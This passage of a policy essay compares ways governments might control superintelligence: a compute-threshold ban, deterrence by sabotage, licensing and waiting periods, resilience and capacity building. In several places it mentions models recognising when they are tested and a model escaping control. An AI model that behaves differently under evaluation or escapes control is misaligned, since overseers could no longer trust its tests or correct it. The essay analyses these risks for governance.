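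Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when a warning sign they had chosen themselves appeared. This is a good way to discourage empty promises from companies, but it would work badly for governments, because a treasury that forfeits a bond to itself loses nothing. An agency would need a different penalty, such as having to publish its failed drills and repeat them in front of the legislature that sets its budget. Some of those results would show an attacker where to strike, so the agency would have a good reason to keep them secret, but it could use the same reason to hide results that were merely embarrassing. A legislature could limit this by letting a few of its members and an outside auditor read every result, including the secret ones.

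## Which approaches ask the least of governments?

A plan that needs less from governments rests on fewer assumptions about them. Most proposals for superintelligence take one of five approaches, though some combine them:

- **Prohibition:** countries agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to do it safely.
- **Deterrence:** countries threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to building it.
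- **Licensing:** companies keep developing AI, but officials can block a model.
- **Resilience:** governments prepare society to withstand harm from AI.
- **Capacity building:** governments acquire the information, staff and tools to make better decisions later.

The table gives rough ratings of how much each approach demands of the seven functions.

| Function | Prohibition | Deterrence | Licensing | Resilience | Capacity building |
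|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Low: the ban comes before the danger | Very high: spy on rivals' projects | Medium: companies must report | Medium: spot incidents early | Low: pay for better information |
| **Understand** | Medium: judge research topics | High: tell dangerous projects from harmless ones | Very high: judge every frontier model | Low: prepare for many threats at once | Medium: hire people who can |
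| **Decide** | Very high, but mostly once | Very high: attack on uncertain evidence | High: repeatedly, under commercial pressure | Low: many small decisions | Low: mostly budgets |
| **Compel** | Very high: companies, scientists and other countries | Low at home | High: stop releases and training | Medium: make hospitals and utilities prepare | Low: some disclosure laws |
| **Verify** | Very high: nearly worldwide | Medium: spying replaces inspection | Medium: domestic laboratories | Low | Low: build the tools |
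| **Respond** | High: sanctions, then sabotage | Very high: sabotage that works | Medium: withdraw a model | High: keep services running | Low |
| **Sustain** | Very high: perhaps decades | High: keep up with new methods | High: every new model | Medium: maintain backups | Medium: yearly budgets |

Capacity building has the lowest ratings, partly because it postpones the hardest decisions. A government that built all of this capacity would still have to use it, probably for one of the other approaches. Counting the high ratings in each column would also be misleading, because deterrence requires little of domestic regulators, but a country that misread its rival could start a war.

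### Is a ban easier to run than a regulator?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and run it through a council, initially as its only members. The treaty would ban training that used more than 10^24 calculations, require approval and monitoring for training that used between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations.

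An inspector can enforce that limit by counting calculations, without judging whether a model is safe, which is a big advantage now that models often recognise when they are being tested. Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so the limit has to be well below the level that seems dangerous. If countries waited until someone had trained a dangerous model, they would have to control everyone who ran it as well as everyone who might train another.

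The ban wouldn't stay this simple, because algorithms improve. Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At half its peak speed, an H100 does about 10^15 low-precision calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit, which is a comfortable margin. But if algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous too. A single invention can also remove much of the margin at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the calculations needed about sevenfold.

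The draft therefore also bans some research. Officials would have to decide which machine learning research advances general AI and which only improves, say, self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers, and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But classifying research requires some of the same experts as licensing models. The 16 permitted chips could also reach the lower limit of 10^22 in about a week, so the chip limit would do little to expose smaller undeclared runs.

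Verification is the most demanding part of a ban for governments. *AI 2040* requires them to account for every owner of about 2,800 H100-equivalents, whereas the draft's limit is 16. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a start-up might be able to afford. Scher and colleagues would have police and intelligence agencies search for chips using sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding something.

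The search would also have to cover nearly the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if China paused too. The researchers expect the two powers to bring in most other countries with security guarantees, access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions. Inspectors might leak trade secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and everyone would forgo some of the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades.

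ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, wants governments to act before they see more evidence of danger. Its head, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) against waiting for "another warning shot". Acting early would remove the need to assume that officials will recognise the crucial moment when it comes, which is one of the most doubtful assumptions about state capacity. But governments would have to make the largest decision of all without the pressure of a crisis. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet and propose starting with transparency and other measures that build confidence.

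So a ban makes decisions about particular models simpler than case-by-case regulation does, but almost everything else is harder. A cruder ban that covered only the largest data centres might be a reasonable compromise for governments of ordinary competence. Inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings instead of looking for groups of 17 chips. This ban would work only until better algorithms made smaller sites dangerous, but it could start much sooner than a stricter one.

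### How much would spies have to know?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a moratorium would be ineffective if nobody could verify it. They expect each great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before it can produce a decisive advantage, and they call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that countries might physically attack data centres or their power supply.

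Deterrence appears to need very little cooperation, since a state can spy on a rival's data centres without permission. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think it would stay stable on its own. Each side would have to publicise its readiness to attack, so that a rival didn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Both would also have to keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes and extremists. The three suggest that inspections and joint off-switches would make deterrence more stable, but these would require much of what a treaty requires.

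*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that for deterrence to succeed, a country must define a red line that it can monitor and tell its rival about. It must also be able and willing to sabotage the rival's project. A huge training run could be a workable red line, because it needs a lot of electricity and may be relatively easy to disrupt. A better algorithm running on existing chips would be a much worse one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence depends on someone detecting a dangerous level of progress and stopping it before it leads to smarter systems.

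Governments have carried out similar sabotage before. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. But the worm took years to develop, and Iran replaced most of the machines fairly quickly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that governments might be too slow to develop the methods they need, and asks whether they could sabotage the same rival repeatedly.

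Knowing when to attack might be harder than attacking. Suppose 5 percent of the foreign projects an intelligence agency watches are dangerous, and the agency correctly flags 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. If a president ordered an attack after every warning, slightly more than half of the attacks would hit harmless projects. The American and British governments made this kind of mistake when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Requiring stronger evidence would prevent many of these mistakes, but would give the dangerous projects more time.

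The leaders on the other side also have to understand the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence works only if the key people already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". It adds that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make projects easier to hide. A private company might also cross a rival's red line without telling its own government. A government would have to monitor its companies closely to prevent an attack on its territory, so deterrence doesn't really spare it the work of domestic regulation.

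The best reply to these critics is that what they criticise will happen anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, repeat the paper's argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, the practical question is how to make the threats less likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation.

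This is a good argument for agreeing on red lines and keeping a hotline open, whatever else governments do, but it isn't much evidence that deterrence would prevent superintelligence. A country may fail to notice a rival's project, or decide that a war would be worse than the project. Deterrence also does nothing about a dangerous system that a country believes it has under control, unless the system frightens a rival.

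### Who has to prove what?

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would rather slow companies down by law. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies or outside testers they licensed would test the model, and the government could block its training and internal use as well as its release. This would close a gap in European and Chinese rules, which mostly apply once a model reaches the public.

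Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, argues that these powers come close to a licence to train. His *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) points out that an agency could stop a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards, even without an imminent risk. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers limits on capability because they reward companies for making models safer. Limits on capability are better for companies but demand more of the regulator. Officials can count chips without trusting the model, whereas a limit on capability depends on tests that the model may recognise.

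Amodei would help officials by placing evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees. Parekh compares them to bank examiners who work on site. Such examiners are good at noticing problems, but this doesn't guarantee anyone will fix them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it.

The simplest part of the plan is a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He has compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because slowing down is not enough.

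Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI begins to improve itself. If each one had to wait in turn, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer wait could be very valuable in a fast takeoff. It would also require relatively little of a regulator, because officials wouldn't have to prove that a model was dangerous before the wait began. They would need to tell whether the model was much more capable than the last one and whether researchers were secretly using it, and embedded evaluators could help with this.

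By contrast, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress in the autumn. The bill would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The risk would have had to involve over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended it.

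Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would have decided everything "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The draft required the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also did not require evaluators to have a licence, and the companies could pay them. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to block a model.

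If government scientists thought a new model had a 10 percent chance of escaping control within a year, most people would want somebody to stop it, but a judge might well find that the risk was not imminent. The Commerce Department would have to win its case using the kinds of tests that British evaluators already find harder to trust. The draft would also have given evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, which could be too slow.

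*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's defence that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The company compared the procedure to emergency action over workplace safety or chemicals. It accepted that the government must be able to meet the standard when necessary, and promised to keep discussing it. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks officials must be able to take a model down first and argue later. He says the government has already done this with Fable 5, in an improvised way that badly damaged relations with allies.

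Mowshowitz has the better argument about timing, and Amodei's November essay moves towards his position. It proposes blocking models through a "well-defined administrative process", without making imminence a condition. For a weak state, the most important issue is what happens to the model while officials work out whether it is dangerous. Under the draft, the model would have stayed in use during that time, so a weak agency would have exercised hardly any control, whereas if companies needed a licence first, a weak agency would cause long delays.

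Those delays would be easier to reverse than a loss of control, but the agency would be tempted to shorten them by letting companies approve their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A licensing system therefore fails safely only if officials are willing to keep companies waiting.

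Congress might pass some version of these ideas in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house. Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits on capability without naming any government role or means of enforcement. Such limits would require almost nothing of governments, but they would fail because a single company could defect, which is Amodei's reason for distrusting self-regulation.

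### What if AI spreads slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think drastic powers of this kind are unnecessary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products that use them, and getting businesses and consumers to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, still has to train its staff, change its procedures and deal with its insurers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

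Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. This suits a government of ordinary competence, because many agencies can share the work and none has to get a single enormous decision right. A health department can improve its surveillance for new diseases while an electricity regulator requires better backups, and one can succeed even if the other fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that policies designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In that case, a worldwide ban on AI research would still do most of its harm but bring few of its benefits.

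But slow adoption protects society only from harms that depend on adoption. An AI company can start using a new model for research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. That research could produce a takeoff while most of the economy still used older systems. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then delay AI companies less than defenders, who have to install new protections in thousands of organisations.

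There is evidence for both views. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models. But Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, even though AI was already doing much of the research and development work. IFP concludes that full automation might only sustain the current trend.

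If the assumption of slow diffusion proved wrong, governments would lose most of the time they need to build resilience. Suppose it took three years to protect a country's water systems against AI-enabled attacks. Working at a steady pace, engineers would finish a quarter of them in the nine months that governments have in *AI 2027*. Some threats might also be much cheaper to create than to defend against, as Scher and colleagues argue about biological weapons. Protecting water systems would still be useful, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe because they reject a fast takeoff. Their approach therefore has no hedge against its most important assumption being wrong, apart from its sensible advice to reduce uncertainty.

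### Preparing before deciding

IFP tries to provide such a hedge. In 2026 it made 23 recommendations for preparing to manage automated AI research without yet deciding whether to slow it. Each was supposed to meet five conditions, including being cheap or useful even if the risks proved small, and not creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody was likely to misuse. If AI research later crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute from that research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

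The recommendations fall into seven areas. The table covers what would happen to each if the government were weaker than IFP hopes, or abused its powers.

| Area | Example | If the government is weak | If it abuses its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Companies disclose how far they have automated research | Outsiders can still use the information | Little added danger |
| **State capacity** | At least $84 million a year for the American testing centre | Staff leave or findings stay secret | Officials tailor findings to please the president |
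| **Risk management** | The testing centre writes guidelines for rapid progress | Companies can ignore them | Officials enforce them selectively |
| **Verification technology** | Build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify | Other governments can copy the design | Monitoring tools could spy on users |
| **Resilience** | Invest in cyber and biological defences | Partial progress still helps | Little added danger |
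| **Extending America's lead** | Close gaps in chip controls | Smugglers get around them | Leaders use the lead to race |
| **International options** | Write guidelines with China | Officials at least know whom to call | Little added danger |

Transparency, resilience and most verification work depend least on governments, because they produce things that people outside government can use. If a legislature ignores a company's report, a journalist or a rival company might still use it. The proposed budget for the American testing centre is over eight times its current $10 million and over four times what the House committee's bill would authorise. The extra money would do less good if the centre kept losing directors and withholding its results.

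Extending America's lead is the least robust area. IFP wants more time to manage the risks, but a president could use that time to widen the lead. Two of the recommendations would also make it easier to power data centres and build more of them. This would help America's economy, but might add to the stock of compute that Davidson fears countries would use in a race if an agreement collapsed.

Most measures that still work under a weak government could not stop a superintelligence. A country with excellent backups and honest company reports would cope better with an accident, but would still have no power to halt a training run. IFP's preparations would make that power easier to obtain later, provided the warning came early enough.

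### Could a state be too strong to be safe?

A state that could halt any training run, find nearly every chip and question researchers about their work would be unusually powerful. If state and society have to stay roughly balanced, as in Bullock and colleagues' idea of a narrow corridor, such a state could threaten liberty even while keeping AI under control. Its officials could use safety rules to punish critics or protect favoured companies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes this fear reasonable, and Hashim thinks it explains why the company's draft bill made models so hard to block.

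Scher and colleagues accept that a future government could misuse the central control of AI infrastructure and the monitoring of researchers in their draft. They reply that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence, and if its owners could control the system, one to ten people might hold power over everyone else.

This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, or never comes, people would live under the new powers for a long time and gain little safety from them. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. That shows such powers are feasible, but it will do little to reassure people who worry about abuse.

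Powers to stop AI are less dangerous than powers to use it. Shutting down a data centre can do a lot of economic damage, but it doesn't give an official control of the model, whereas seizing the model and its compute might. Stopping powers become much more dangerous when a government can apply them selectively, because it can threaten one company until that company complies. They are most dangerous if the government exempts its own projects. A president who could halt every private laboratory while a military one continued would nearly have a monopoly on superintelligence.

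An international ban has an advantage over domestic licensing here, because Chinese inspectors would have good reason to look for a secret American military project, and American inspectors would do the same in China. Deterrence provides a similar check through spying, but gives more power to intelligence agencies, which voters and judges can rarely observe. *Against racing to AGI* adds that countries trying to stay competitive under deterrence would want AI systems that strongly favoured them while policing their rivals. Such systems could also be dangerous to those countries' own citizens.

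At home, Congress could let officials act quickly while limiting how long they acted alone. The workplace safety law that Anthropic cited already does this. The labour secretary can ask a court to stop an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, but an order issued this way lasts at most five days. A similar order for AI could apply to both companies and government laboratories. Five days might be too short to investigate a frontier model, so Congress could allow longer. But officials would have to publish their reasons and return to court before the deadline, and the model would stay off while the judge decided.
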